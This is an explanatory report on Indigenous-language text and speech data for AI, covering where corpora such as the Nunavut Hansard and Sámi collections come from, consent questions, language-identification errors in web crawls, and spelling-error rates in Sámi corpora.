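# Indigenous-language data for AI: quality, consent and effects on model performance

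## What is an Indigenous-language corpus, and where does it come from?

A corpus is a collection of text or recorded speech that linguists use to study a language and engineers use to train computer models of it. An Indigenous-language corpus holds the language of a people who lived in a territory before colonisation, or before the present state was formed, and who identify as Indigenous. Such languages include Inuktitut in Arctic Canada, the Sámi languages of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and Cherokee in the United States. Text in these languages now goes into chatbots, translation services and speech software, and the companies and researchers who collect it often neither speak the language nor ask the people who do. Critics say that much of the text is too poor in quality to train models on and that the collectors had no right to take it.

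### What a corpus is for

A language model learns by predicting words. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I was a bad student, I used to skip". A trained model rates "class" as a likely next word, "rope" as unlikely and "clamoring" as next to impossible. During training, the model makes predictions like this across the whole corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. If a misspelling is more common in the corpus than the correct form, the model will tend to produce the misspelling. Few languages have enough text for a model of their own, so developers usually train one model on dozens or hundreds of languages, hoping that what it learns from English carries over to the rest.

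Machine translation works best with a parallel corpus, which is a set of sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. Speech recognition needs recordings with transcripts, preferably from many speakers. Speech synthesis turns text into speech, and developers often build it from clean recordings of one or a few people, so listeners may recognise whose voice it is based on. All of these systems also need a test set, which is text or speech that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure how well the system works.

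### Where the text and recordings come from

The biggest general source is the web crawl, an automatic download of web pages in bulk. The Common Crawl Foundation publishes the largest public one. To turn such downloads into training text, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, took almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. They dropped adult sites, extracted the text from the page code and set aside the roughly 40% of documents that their software recognised as English. A language identification program then guessed the language of each remaining document, and other programs removed near-duplicates and documents that looked like junk. That left 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

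The pages in a web crawl come from anyone who has put up a website, and they wrote for their visitors. Someone who posted a page of Sámi stories in 2005 had no reason to think about language models. Someone posting one in 2026 would almost certainly think about them, but knowing that crawlers exist does not amount to agreeing to them.

Crawled web text in small languages also often comes from a narrow range of sites. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

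Some Indigenous-language Wikipedias are written by speakers of the language. The Inari Sámi edition, in a language of northern Finland, began with the speakers' own language association. Students write articles for it as coursework, and the intended readers are the children at the Inari Sámi school, according to *The Inari Saami Wikipedia* (Brecciaroli, 2021). The Atikamekw edition in Quebec grew out of a secondary school on the Manawan reserve, in a project that Casemajor, Coocoo and Gentelet ran with the Atikamekw Nation and describe in *Openness, Inclusion and Self-Affirmation* (2019). These editions are exceptions, at least in the Arctic. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which only 7 of 45 Indigenous Wikipedias around the pole had native speakers among their authors. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* records that Wikimedia's language committee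 accepted a proposal to close that edition because only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades and machine translators had filled it with nonsense. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that bots also wrote much of the smaller editions. Wikipedia's contributors publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work, and Wikipedia was already standard training text when the Inari Sámi edition started, but a student writing for ten-year-olds may still not have expected the articles to be used to train AI.

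Missionaries, churches and Bible societies produced religious translations for worship and conversion, in many cases before computers existed. These texts are short by the standards of the field. The Inuktitut Bible in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), for example, has 31,103 lines. Religious translations still make up a large share of the data for many Indigenous languages because little other text is available.

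The best-documented case of government text is in Inuktitut. Nunavut is a Canadian territory where about two thirds of the people grew up with a variety of Inuktut, the group of dialects that includes Inuktitut. Its Legislative Assembly publishes its debates, the Hansard, in Inuktitut and English. *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results* (Joanis, Knowles and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus of about 1.3 million matched sentence pairs, with 8.07 million words of Inuktitut and 17.3 million of English, taken from 687 days of debate between April 1999 and June 2017. The Assembly itself provided the Word files. National Research Council Canada, where most of the team worked, says that experts from the Pirurvik Centre matched around 8,500 pairs by hand to check the matching software.

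How the record was made matters for anyone who learns Inuktitut from it. Until about 2005, staff transcribed the English speeches and the live English interpretation of the Inuktitut speeches, then translated the full transcript into Inuktitut. Speeches given in Inuktitut were therefore translated into English and back before appearing in the Inuktitut version. Since then, staff have based both versions on the speeches or their live interpretation.

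The Assembly could partly have foreseen that its records would be used to train AI. The clerks wrote for members and the public, but *Aligning a Parallel English-Chinese Corpus Statistically with Lexical Criteria* shows that researchers were using the Canadian and Hong Kong parliamentary records to study automatic translation years before Nunavut existed. The first Nunavut corpus came out in 2003. Use in a commercial product from California was harder to predict. Cabin Radio's *How Google Translate learned Inuktut* reports that translated documents from Nunavut government proceedings helped to train Google's system. Google's engineers had a base model working before they approached Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organisation of Inuit in Canada, for feedback.

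Greenland has a similar store of text. The law there requires government documents in both Danish and Greenlandic, and the newspaper Sermitsiaq has published every article in both languages since 1958. The paper's staff in 1958 could not have had neural networks in mind, but its current management could make an informed choice when the firm Media Catch persuaded it to try an AI translator, according to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024).

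Linguists, teachers and language offices make dictionaries and teaching materials for learners. These sources are small, but somebody has usually checked them. *A Summary of the First Workshop on Language Technology for Language Documentation* (2020) describes a prototype Inuktitut dictionary that splits a word into its parts and shows example sentences from the Nunavut legislature. *A Digital Corpus of St. Lawrence Island Yupik* (2021) describes a project in Alaska that digitised all the Yupik materials at the school in Gambell and part of the Alaska Native Language Archive's holdings. The archive also has Soviet-era Yupik texts, mostly in Cyrillic, which the linguist Michael Krauss gathered from libraries in the Soviet Union. The researchers plan to pair many of the texts with their English or Russian translations, which would make school readers usable as data for machine translation.

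This applies even more strongly to archives of recordings, which anthropologists and linguists made for research, some of them more than a century ago. *Scraped Without Asking*, by the blogger rawveg, begins with Jesse Walter Fewkes taking a wax-cylinder phonograph into the field in March 1890. The speakers recorded then did not agree to the use of their recordings in voice software.

A few corpora were intended for language technology from the start. The Arctic University of Norway and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament have gathered Sámi texts since at least 2006 through agreements with publishers, broadcasters and individual writers, and the newspaper Ávvir gave all its volumes from 1996 onwards. According to Wiechetek and colleagues, who build Sámi language tools at the university, most writers were happy to share their work provided it was used only to develop tools and was not published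 in full. This was before large language models, and the writers were thinking of tools such as spelling checkers.

### Why the corpora are so small

Wiechetek and colleagues set out the size of the available corpora in the Nordic countries.

| Language | Corpus, million words | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Swedish | 14,400 | 1,440 |
| Finnish | 14,100 | 2,350 |
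| North Sámi | 35 | 1,750 |
| Inari Sámi | 3.16 | 10,533 |
| South Sámi | 2 | 4,000 |
| Lule Sámi | 1.18 | 905 |
| Kven | 0.5 | 100 |

Norwegian has 10,000 times as much text as South Sámi, mostly because it has more speakers and partly because Norway's National Library has digitised everything ever published in the country. Both languages have 4,000 words of text per speaker. Inari Sámi has by far the most text per speaker in the table. If South Sámi speakers published at the Inari Sámi rate, their corpus would grow from 2 million words to about 5 million.

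That would still be very little text for a large language model. In 2024, the smallest corpus that Wiechetek and colleagues knew had produced a usable one was Icelandic, with 2.7 billion words. They estimate that a community of 700 people would have to write non-stop for ten years to produce enough text for a basic model. To match the Icelandic corpus in that time, each person, including small children, would have to write over 1,000 words a day. The Icelandic figure reflects what people had built by then, not a fixed minimum. Translation systems need far less text, and a multilingual model can include a language with hardly any, even if it handles that language badly. Still, no plausible amount of effort would bring so small a community's corpus up to the size of the Icelandic one.

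Inari Sámi, which has about 450 speakers, also shows how much effort it takes to produce text in a small language. In *Strengthening the Literacy of an Indigenous Language*, Olthuis and colleagues describe a campaign to find a hundred writers for it. Before the campaign, only one person wrote regularly and continuously. There are still no full-time authors; journalists, translators and researchers write books as a hobby or on small grants. In 2016 the organisers surveyed people who could write the language, and 43 replied, almost a third of the total. Most wrote daily, but mostly phone messages and emails, which never reach a corpus and presumably shouldn't. More than half had learnt Inari Sámi as a second language. One respondent estimated that they wrote it half as fast as Finnish, and a teacher has to press two keys for every special letter.

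Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications do not support over 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. People who cannot easily type in their language will not produce much digital text for a corpus.

Word counts are somewhat misleading across languages. An Inuktitut word combines a root with many suffixes and can express as much as an English clause, which is why 8 million words of Inuktitut in the Hansard correspond to 17 million of English. Correcting for this would roughly double the Inuktitut count, a small change next to a ratio of 10,000.

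### Indigenous and low-resource

Engineers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text or speech. Many Indigenous languages are low-resource, and Manuel Mager Hois's lecture in Mexico City, reported in Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages in the age of AI* (2026), was about this shortage in the Americas. But "low-resource" does not mean "Indigenous". Nicholas and Bhatia list Amharic as low-resource, along with Cherokee and Haitian Creole, though Amharic has tens of millions of speakers and a long history as a language of state. Kven has a smaller corpus than any Sámi language in the table, but Norway recognises the Kvens as a national minority, not as an Indigenous people. Inuktitut is an Indigenous language, but Joanis and colleagues say that their corpus moves Inuktitut–English translation out of low-resource status, at least for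 parliamentary language.

The difference affects whether evidence about one language applies to another. A finding about scarce or noisy text in Amharic may well hold for Cherokee, since the training software is the same. But a claim that a people has the right to govern its language data rests on that people's history and standing, not on the size of its corpus.

### Quality and consent

The quality of a text depends on whether it is in the language its label names, makes sense, and follows the spelling and grammar that the community or its language body has agreed on. The last test is hard to apply to the many languages that, as *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out, have no official spelling. Consent concerns how the collector got the text and whether the people with a claim to it agreed to this use.

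A corpus can have consent without accuracy, or the reverse, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. The Nunavut Assembly supplied its Hansard willingly, yet when two Inuktitut experts reviewed the passages they had matched differently, they flagged 41% of them as incomplete or incorrect translations. The share in the whole corpus is probably much lower, since they reviewed only the disputed passages. A linguist's transcript may be nearly faultless and still end up in a training set without the speaker's family knowing.

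Consent and quality may nonetheless be linked in practice. Smart and colleagues observe that developers are unlikely to know most of the languages in their training data, and Wiechetek and colleagues add that bad performance is then hard to notice. A collector who has to ask permission has to meet speakers, who can read the text, while one who simply downloads it may have nobody who can tell a good page from gibberish. If so, data taken without permission should tend to be worse and stay bad for longer.

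It is reasonable to guess that text checked by speakers was also collected with their community's consent, but this may not hold. A company can pay proofreaders without ever approaching the community, or a community can license an archive that nobody has checked. Speakers may also first read the text after it has been collected. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes joint hackathons in which speakers of under-served languages labelled web text to test how well software identifies their languages.

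## How much of the labelled web text is in the right language?

Web pages rarely specify their language, so software predicts the language labels in a crawled corpus. These labels are nearly always right for English, but most of the text labelled Cherokee or Aymara can be something else, and a developer who reads neither language may not notice.

### How software sorts a crawl

Language identification programs learn from text whose language the developers already know. Programs fast enough to process billions of pages mostly count n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The run "ing", for example, is much more common in English than in most languages. The program uses these counts to score every language in its training data and picks the one with the highest score. For *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained a program of this kind at Google on 1,629 language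 varieties. Their training text came from Wikipedia, from other sites in a known language and from native speakers they asked to write sentences.

Developers sort a crawl by running a language identifier on the extracted text, either sentence by sentence or on whole documents. The identifier returns a language and a confidence score, and developers discard text that scores below a cut-off. Caswell and colleagues labelled each sentence, gave the document its most common label and discarded the sentences that disagreed. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used the identifier GlotLID and set each language's cut-off one standard deviation below that language's median confidence score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. A single cut-off for all languages would discard too much text in languages with a close relative, because the identifier rarely gives such text a high score.

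A language identifier can only assign the labels it has. CLD3, a widely used identifier from Google, covers 107 languages, and GlotLID covers about 1,880. If a page is in a language without a label, the identifier labels it as another language or gives it a score so low that the developers drop it. Even for many small languages that have a label, the training text is mostly religious, so the identifier does worse on other kinds of text.

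### Why an accurate classifier can produce a useless corpus

Language labels are least accurate for rare languages, mainly because so little web text is written in them. Suppose a crawl contains 1 billion sentences, of which 1,000 are in the target language. A classifier that finds 95% of those and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the rest will keep 950 genuine sentences and about 1 million in other languages. Just under 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the target language.

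For a language that makes up 400 million of the billion sentences, roughly the share of English, the same classifier would keep 380 million genuine sentences and 600,000 false ones, so 99.8% of the resulting corpus would be in the right language. In a laboratory test with 1,000 sentences in the target language and 1,000 in others, it would keep 950 genuine sentences and one false one, which is 99.9% right.

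Caswell and colleagues make this argument with numbers of their own: 100 billion web pages, 10,000 of them in the target language, and a classifier that finds 99% of those and wrongly accepts 0.01% of the rest. About 0.1% of what it collects is genuine. They also give the general formula. Let *x* be the share of the web in the target language, *r* the share of that text which the classifier finds (its recall) and *f* the share of other text that it wrongly accepts (its false positive rate). The genuine share of the corpus, or precision, is then

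*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

When *x* is tiny, the share of the corpus that is genuine depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, *f*. In the billion-sentence example, raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only 50 sentences, too few to make a noticeable difference. For even half the corpus to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

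The same thing happened on the real web. Caswell and colleagues ran a 224-language identifier over about 100 billion documents. Its median F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 96.8% on clean test text. But when fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, judged samples from the crawl in 17 languages, the median precision was 5.5%. Four of the 17 are Indigenous languages: Cherokee, Guaraní (Paraguay and its neighbours), Aymara (the Andes) and Tamazight, which Amazigh people speak in North Africa. The share of sentences in the right language for each of these four was as follows:

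| Language | Initial crawl | Known-word filter | Distinctive-word filter | Neural identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Tamazight | 6% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Guaraní | 4% | 12% | 44% | 23% |
| Aymara | 2.1% | 86.2% | 76.4% | 94.6% |

The known-word filter drops a sentence if fewer than a fifth of its words are on a word list for the language. The distinctive-word filter keeps a sentence if it has at least one word that is common in the language and rare on the rest of the web. The neural identifier is a larger model that Caswell and colleagues trained partly on the noisy crawl. No method is best for every language, so a developer would need somebody who reads the language to find out which to use. For Guaraní, even the best of the three left a corpus in which more than half the text was not Guaraní.

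### What turns up under the wrong label

Each language tends to collect its own kind of mislabelled text, because even a small quirk in the classifier has billions of chances to cause errors. Some letters of the Cherokee syllabary look like Latin capitals, so people use them to decorate posts in English, and the neural identifier could not reject these posts. Most of the Aymara crawl was garbled text from old non-standard fonts. Broken PDFs made up about three quarters of the crawl for Yucatec Maya. For Oromo, a language of Ethiopia with tens of millions of speakers, half the sentences contained the English word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is one of the most common four-letter sequences in Oromo.

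Text in a closely related language is harder to spot than a page of broken PDF labelled as Aymara. Much of the text that the identifier labelled Nigerian Pidgin was English, and many sentences are identical in the two languages. If the related language has no label, the identifier has to give the text another language's label. Most of the "Uyghur" crawl was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the identifier had been trained to recognise only in Cyrillic.

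### The audit of 2021

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined five public collections that many researchers were using, whereas Caswell and colleagues had mostly examined Google's own unpublished crawl. Two of the five, OSCAR and mC4, contain monolingual text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, are parallel corpora. Developers had trained well-known multilingual models on these collections, including Google's mT5 on mC4.

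The team recruited 51 volunteers from the language technology community, who knew roughly 70 languages between them, to check 205 corpora. They took a random sample of 100 lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer, and one person judged each line. The volunteers labelled correct lines as natural, boilerplate or very short. They labelled incorrect lines as the wrong language, not language at all or, in parallel corpora, a translation that did not match.

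| Collection | Corpora audited | Correct, average by language | Correct, average by sentence | Corpora under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of the 205 corpora, and in 87 less than half of the text was usable. The best-known case involving an Indigenous language is mC4, where much of the text labelled Hawaiian was in Twi, a language of Ghana. CLD3, the tool used to identify languages for mC4, apparently had no label for Twi. The mC4 text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was largely in Kinyarwanda.

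The figure of 87 overstates the wrong-language problem because it also counts bad translations. In WikiMatrix, an average of 68% of lines paired sentences in the right two languages but with different meanings, and only 6% were in a wrong language. The monolingual corpora in OSCAR and mC4 are a fairer test, and 20 of those 99 were less than half correct. Some of the corpora with nothing correct were tiny. When Caswell and colleagues looked at OSCAR a year earlier, its Central Bikol and Chavacano corpora each consisted of one wrong sentence.

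The figure of 87 out of 205 can't be used as an estimate for all multilingual data, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately took the smallest corpora in each collection and then added languages for which they had a speaker. But they also told the volunteers to be lenient, so the accepted lines may include many that a careful reader would reject. Where no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. To test how well this worked, the team had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work. The two groups agreed on whether a line was acceptable 98% of the time in OSCAR and 79% in CCAligned. Non-speakers can evidently recognise a bad corpus, but they are less reliable at judging whether a translation is right.

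Kreutzer and colleagues also found 83 corpora with non-standard or wrong language codes, most of them in JW300, a collection from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. JW300 labelled text as being in 48 sign languages when it was actually in spoken languages, mainly English and Spanish. The pages probably got these labels because they had embedded videos with sign language interpretation. The "Zambian Sign Language" corpus paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

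### How averages hid the problem

These corpora had been in use for some time before anyone reported this. The columns of averages in the table show why. If a collection has a million English sentences, all correct, and a thousand Hawaiian ones, all wrong, it is 99.9% correct when averaged by sentence but 50% correct when averaged by language, and it is useless for building a Hawaiian model. In mC4, English alone supplied 36% of the sentences, and the eight largest languages together supplied more than 63%, nearly all of them correct. An average by sentence therefore mostly reflects the data in English, Russian, Spanish and a few other languages.

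Developers also judged their corpora by how well models trained on them performed, mainly in large languages. CCAligned's developers tested its sentence pairs by training translation systems for six European languages, so a bad Hawaiian or Lingala corpus could not lower the scores.

### What filtering costs

Filtering noisy corpora with a better language identifier removes many mislabelled sentences, but it also removes many correct ones. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a neural identifier like that of Caswell and colleagues to the CCAligned corpora that were less than half correct. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but 77.5% of recall was lost. With those figures, a corpus of 10,000 sentences, 1,380 of them good, would be left with about 310 good sentences and roughly 400 bad ones. Lingala, a major language of the Congo, had the best result, going from 8% to 80% correct, but it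 lost half its good sentences and shrank from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

A developer of English models can discard sentences because there is always more English. For a small language, the discarded sentences may be most of what exists online. OSCAR's identifier was cautious about rare languages, and its Indigenous-language corpora were fairly clean but very small. Caswell and colleagues judged all of the Nahuatl corpus (60 sentences) and 81.5% of the Guaraní corpus (81 sentences) to be in the right language.

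Losing good text can be better or worse than keeping bad text, depending on how the developer plans to use it. A developer who can work with speakers of the language could keep the noisy corpus and have them pick out the good sentences. Without speakers, the small, clean corpus is probably safer, even if it is too small to train a model on.

### Language identification in 2026

Language identifiers have improved since 2021 and now cover far more languages, but scores on clean text still overstate their accuracy on web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set to measure the difference. Its documents come from two recent Common Crawl snapshots and from MADLAD-400, an older crawled corpus. More than 80 volunteers, mostly native speakers who work in language technology, highlighted the lines in their own languages. The test set has 373,230 lines in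 109 language varieties, 78 of which have at least 100 lines.

The team then ran eight identifiers on it. The table shows each identifier's average F1, with every language counted equally. The last column shows scores on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences in a different, larger set of languages.

| Identifier | CommonLID languages covered | F1, covered languages | F1, all 109 | F1 on FLORES+, covered languages |
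|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86.2 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 67.9 |

GlotLID, the language identifier used for FineWeb2, scores 96.5 on clean sentences but only 68.6 on web text. It labelled a line of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a French line about Calvin Klein's websites as Northern Sotho. Losing such lines barely affects the English and French corpora, but web text contains so many of them that they may make up nearly all of the small corpora they are wrongly added to.

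GlotLID's false positive rate averaged 0.006% across all the team's test sets together, which covered 1,351 languages. That is low by most standards, but in the billion-sentence example it would still let in 60,000 wrongly labelled sentences beside the 950 genuine ones. About 1.6% of the corpus would be in the right language, which is 16 times the earlier share but still too little to make the corpus usable.

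The test may even overstate the identifiers' accuracy. Volunteers could not search the whole web for their languages, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues showed them documents that an existing identifier had selected. The test therefore excluded text that every identifier misses. For the same reason, some speakers of smaller languages had hardly anything to annotate at the hackathons.

CommonLID offers very little direct evidence about Indigenous languages. It does not include Māori, Hawaiian or any Sámi language. Its only Indigenous language of the Americas is Guaraní, with 548 lines. Guaraní is unusual because it has millions of speakers, most of them Paraguayans who do not identify as Indigenous. Annotators tagged 34 lines as both Guaraní and Spanish, which people in Paraguay mix. The test also has 116 lines of Kabyle, an Amazigh language of Algeria, and 405 of Crimean Tatar, whose speakers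 Ukraine recognises as an Indigenous people. Any conclusion about languages such as Cherokee or Inari Sámi has to be inferred from the results for other small languages. That inference seems reasonable, since Cherokee and Inari Sámi have even less training text than most of the languages in the test.

Large language models might eventually replace the specialised programs. On a sample of the combined test data covering 1,351 languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored an F1 of 70.3, against 90.0 for GlotLID. On 76 better-supported languages they were almost level, at 91.8 and 93.5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. The comparison also favours GlotLID, because the only test text for many rare languages is the Bible, which GlotLID was trained on. Still, running a large model on every page of a crawl would take far more computing power than counting n-grams.

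### Navajo, Cherokee and the Northern Iroquoian languages

Two small studies in 2025 tested Google's commercial language identifier on Indigenous languages of North America. *Is It Navajo?* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 10,000 sentences of Navajo, the most widely spoken Native American language in the United States. The tool had no label for Navajo, so it misidentified every sentence, assigning them to at least twenty other languages, including Icelandic, Lingala, Wolof and Northern Sámi. If a developer sorted a web crawl with this tool, some of the Navajo text would end up in the Northern Sámi corpus, contaminating that corpus and reducing the text available for Navajo.

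Yang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on Navajo and those twenty languages. It was 97% accurate overall and found 99% of the Navajo sentences, with a precision that rounds to 100%. They take this as evidence that a small, targeted tool can do what Google's does not. The result is good evidence that Navajo is easy to tell from languages such as Icelandic, but the test had about as many Navajo sentences as Polish ones, and Navajo is far rarer than Polish on the web. A precision that rounds to 100% could still mean that the classifier wrongly labelled up to nine of the test's 36,483 other sentences as Navajo. At that rate, it would mislabel nearly 250,000 of every billion non-Navajo sentences.

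Yang and colleagues also tested the classifier on 107 sentences in four Apache languages, which are related to Navajo but were not in its training data. It labelled 91 of them as Navajo. They present this as a sign that the model generalises across the language family. That may help someone who wants any text in the family and can sort it by hand. For someone building a Navajo corpus, it is the "Uyghur" problem again, and an Apache community would presumably not want its texts labelled as Navajo.

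Eggleston, Cacioli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, ran 5,000 Cherokee sentences through Google's tool, which returned "undetermined" for every one. The tool assigned the 120 sentences they collected in five Northern Iroquoian languages (Mohawk, Seneca, Cayuga, Onondaga and Oneida) to unrelated languages. Eggleston and colleagues consider the Cherokee result the worse failure because the tool did not attempt a guess. For building corpora, it is arguably the better one, because the Cherokee text is lost either way but "undetermined" keeps it out of another language's corpus.

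The study's own classifier, trained to tell Cherokee from ten other languages, found all the Cherokee sentences, but 18% of what it labelled Cherokee was in one of the other languages. This is odd because Cherokee has its own script, which none of the ten uses. A program that only checked for Cherokee letters ought to do better on this test, although on the open web it would also collect English text that uses those letters as decoration. No native speaker checked the data, and the study did not produce an identifier for the five Northern Iroquoian languages.

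Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) state in *What is it?* that no major commercial language identifier supports any Native American language, and they propose building a general one. Their claim covers only language detection in commercial products. Google Translate already offered Inuktut, but translation is a separate function. Google's researchers had a working label for Cherokee in 2020, so the obstacle does not seem to be technical. Google may have added languages since these tests.

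### Has anyone checked the newer corpora?

Developers of crawled corpora took the 2021 audit seriously. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google corpus whose developers checked every language before releasing it. Two of them divided up 498 languages, partly by which scripts they could read, and inspected 20 documents in each. They did not speak most of the languages. They kept text that looked plausible, and for unfamiliar languages they searched the web for a few sentences to see what kind of site the sentences came from. They dropped 79 languages, relabelled five datasets that were in the wrong language, and asked speakers about six more that looked suspicious. The published corpus has 419 languages, including 66 from the Americas and 26 from Oceania.

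An attentive reader checking a sample of 20 documents would notice if a Hawaiian corpus were full of Twi, but would often miss less obvious errors. If one document in ten is in the wrong language, the sample has a 12% chance of containing none of them, and a reader who does not know the language may not recognise the ones it does contain. Kudugunta and colleagues aimed only to leave out languages where most of the text was noise, so a corpus that is 40% noise could pass.

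For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues relied more on automatic checks. They compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others, and counted the documents that contained none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this check. For some small languages related to a large one, more than 90% of documents could be in the wrong language. They removed the documents that failed from the affected languages, unless the web address suggested the page was in the right language. In a hand check of three lower-resource languages, precision improved by almost 30% in some cases.

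The quality of a word list depends on the text it comes from. Penedo and colleagues, compiling a different list of each language's most frequent words, found that some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words got onto it. A list also excludes only the languages its makers compared it with, so a Navajo list made without Apache text might let Apache through. If a language has no agreed spelling, the filter could also discard good pages whose writers spell words differently from the list.

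Closer checks of FineWeb2 have so far covered European languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (October 2026) examines its Slovak portion, using an AI agent to write tests that separate good text from bad and that other developers can rerun. The earlier audits it lists cover the 205 corpora from 2021, one English corpus, the non-English Wikipedias and Lombard, a regional language of Italy. None of these focuses on Indigenous languages, and there seems to be no published figure for how much of the FineWeb2 text labelled Navajo or Hawaiian is in those languages. An agent could probably write tests for them too, but someone who reads the language would have to check that the tests work.

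## Is the text that is in the right language well written?

Language identification does not measure how well a text is written. A page counts as South Sámi even if it is misspelled or arranges South Sámi words in Norwegian patterns. A developer who removes every broken PDF and every line of football tags may still have a corpus that speakers would want to correct before using it in a classroom.

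### Spelling errors in four Sámi languages

Wiechetek and colleagues report how many sentences in their Sámi corpora contain a non-word, a string of letters that is not a form of any word in the language, such as "teh" in English. Counting non-words misses typing errors that produce a real word, such as "form" for "from". In a smaller amount of text, experts marked the errors by hand, including grammatical errors.

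| Language | Sentences in corpus | Sentences with a non-word | Hand-marked errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sámi | 4,647,443 | 9.4% | 14.8 |
| Lule Sámi | 225,138 | 10.6% | 13.2 |
| South Sámi | 302,640 | 13.4% | 38.2 |
| Inari Sámi | 418,475 | 5.0% | 7.1 |

A token is usually a word or a punctuation mark. Wiechetek and colleagues had no matching count for English, but they estimated from quick samples with spelling checkers that fewer than 1% of sentences in large English corpora contain a non-word.

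South Sámi looks worse than Lule Sámi partly because its sentences are longer, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain a non-word. If the published word counts cover the same texts, the average sentence has 6.6 words in South Sámi and 5.2 in Lule Sámi, so many of the sentences must be headings or list items. If we count only one non-word in each sentence that has any, both languages have at least 2 per 100 words, compared with 1.2 in North Sámi and 0.7 in Inari Sámi.

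A 2014 survey by Sjur Moshagen, a member of the same team, found much higher error rates, with misspellings in 9.02% of South Sámi words and 5.2% of Lule Sámi words, against 0.65% in Icelandic. These rates are hard to reconcile with the newer ones. If 9% of South Sámi words were misspelled, nearly half of all 6.6-word sentences should contain an error, over three times the share in the table. Perhaps the survey used less carefully edited texts, or also counted misspellings that happen to be real words. Both sources show at least three times as many errors per word in South and Lule Sámi as in Icelandic, but the exact rate is uncertain.

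The hand-marked figure for South Sámi, 38 errors per 100 tokens, is very high, but the marked texts came from earlier work on errors and so may be worse than average. Still, the gap between 2 and 38 suggests that an automatic check misses most of what an expert would correct. Much of the text in these corpora came from newspapers, publishers and public bodies, which presumably employ editors, so text from a web crawl would probably have more errors.

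For the many languages without an official spelling, no comparable rate is possible.

### Where the errors come from

South Sámi got its written standard in 1978, when the school authorities in Norway and Sweden adopted the one a Sámi language committee had recommended in 1976. The grammar that set it out followed in 1982 and the dictionary in 1993. Anyone who left school before 1978 learned to write the language without the standard, if they learned at all. Parts of the grammar are still unsettled, because the language is changing and the language body has not ruled on every variant.

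The alphabet also causes problems. The standard uses *ö* and *æ*, but Swedish keyboards have *ö* and *ä*, and Norwegian keyboards have *ø* and *æ*. Writers tend to use the letters of the country they live in, so a program that compares strings of letters treats two spellings of one word as different words. The three main dialects also differ slightly in sounds and word endings. These differences don't trouble a human reader much, but they divide the already small number of examples of each word among different forms, and they make models harder to score.

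Wiechetek and colleagues also point out that most of the writers in the corpus learned South Sámi at school, in a few hours of lessons a week. About 2,000 people are ethnically South Sámi, and between 300 and 500 of them speak the language.

That explanation is plausible, but Inari Sámi complicates it. More than half the Inari Sámi writers who answered the 2016 survey had learned the language as a second language, yet their corpus has the lowest error rate of the four. Its rate per word is about the same as the one Moshagen found for Icelandic, although the two counts used different methods. So having many second-language writers does not necessarily give a corpus a high error rate. It may matter more how much teaching the writers had and whether somebody corrects their work before it is published.

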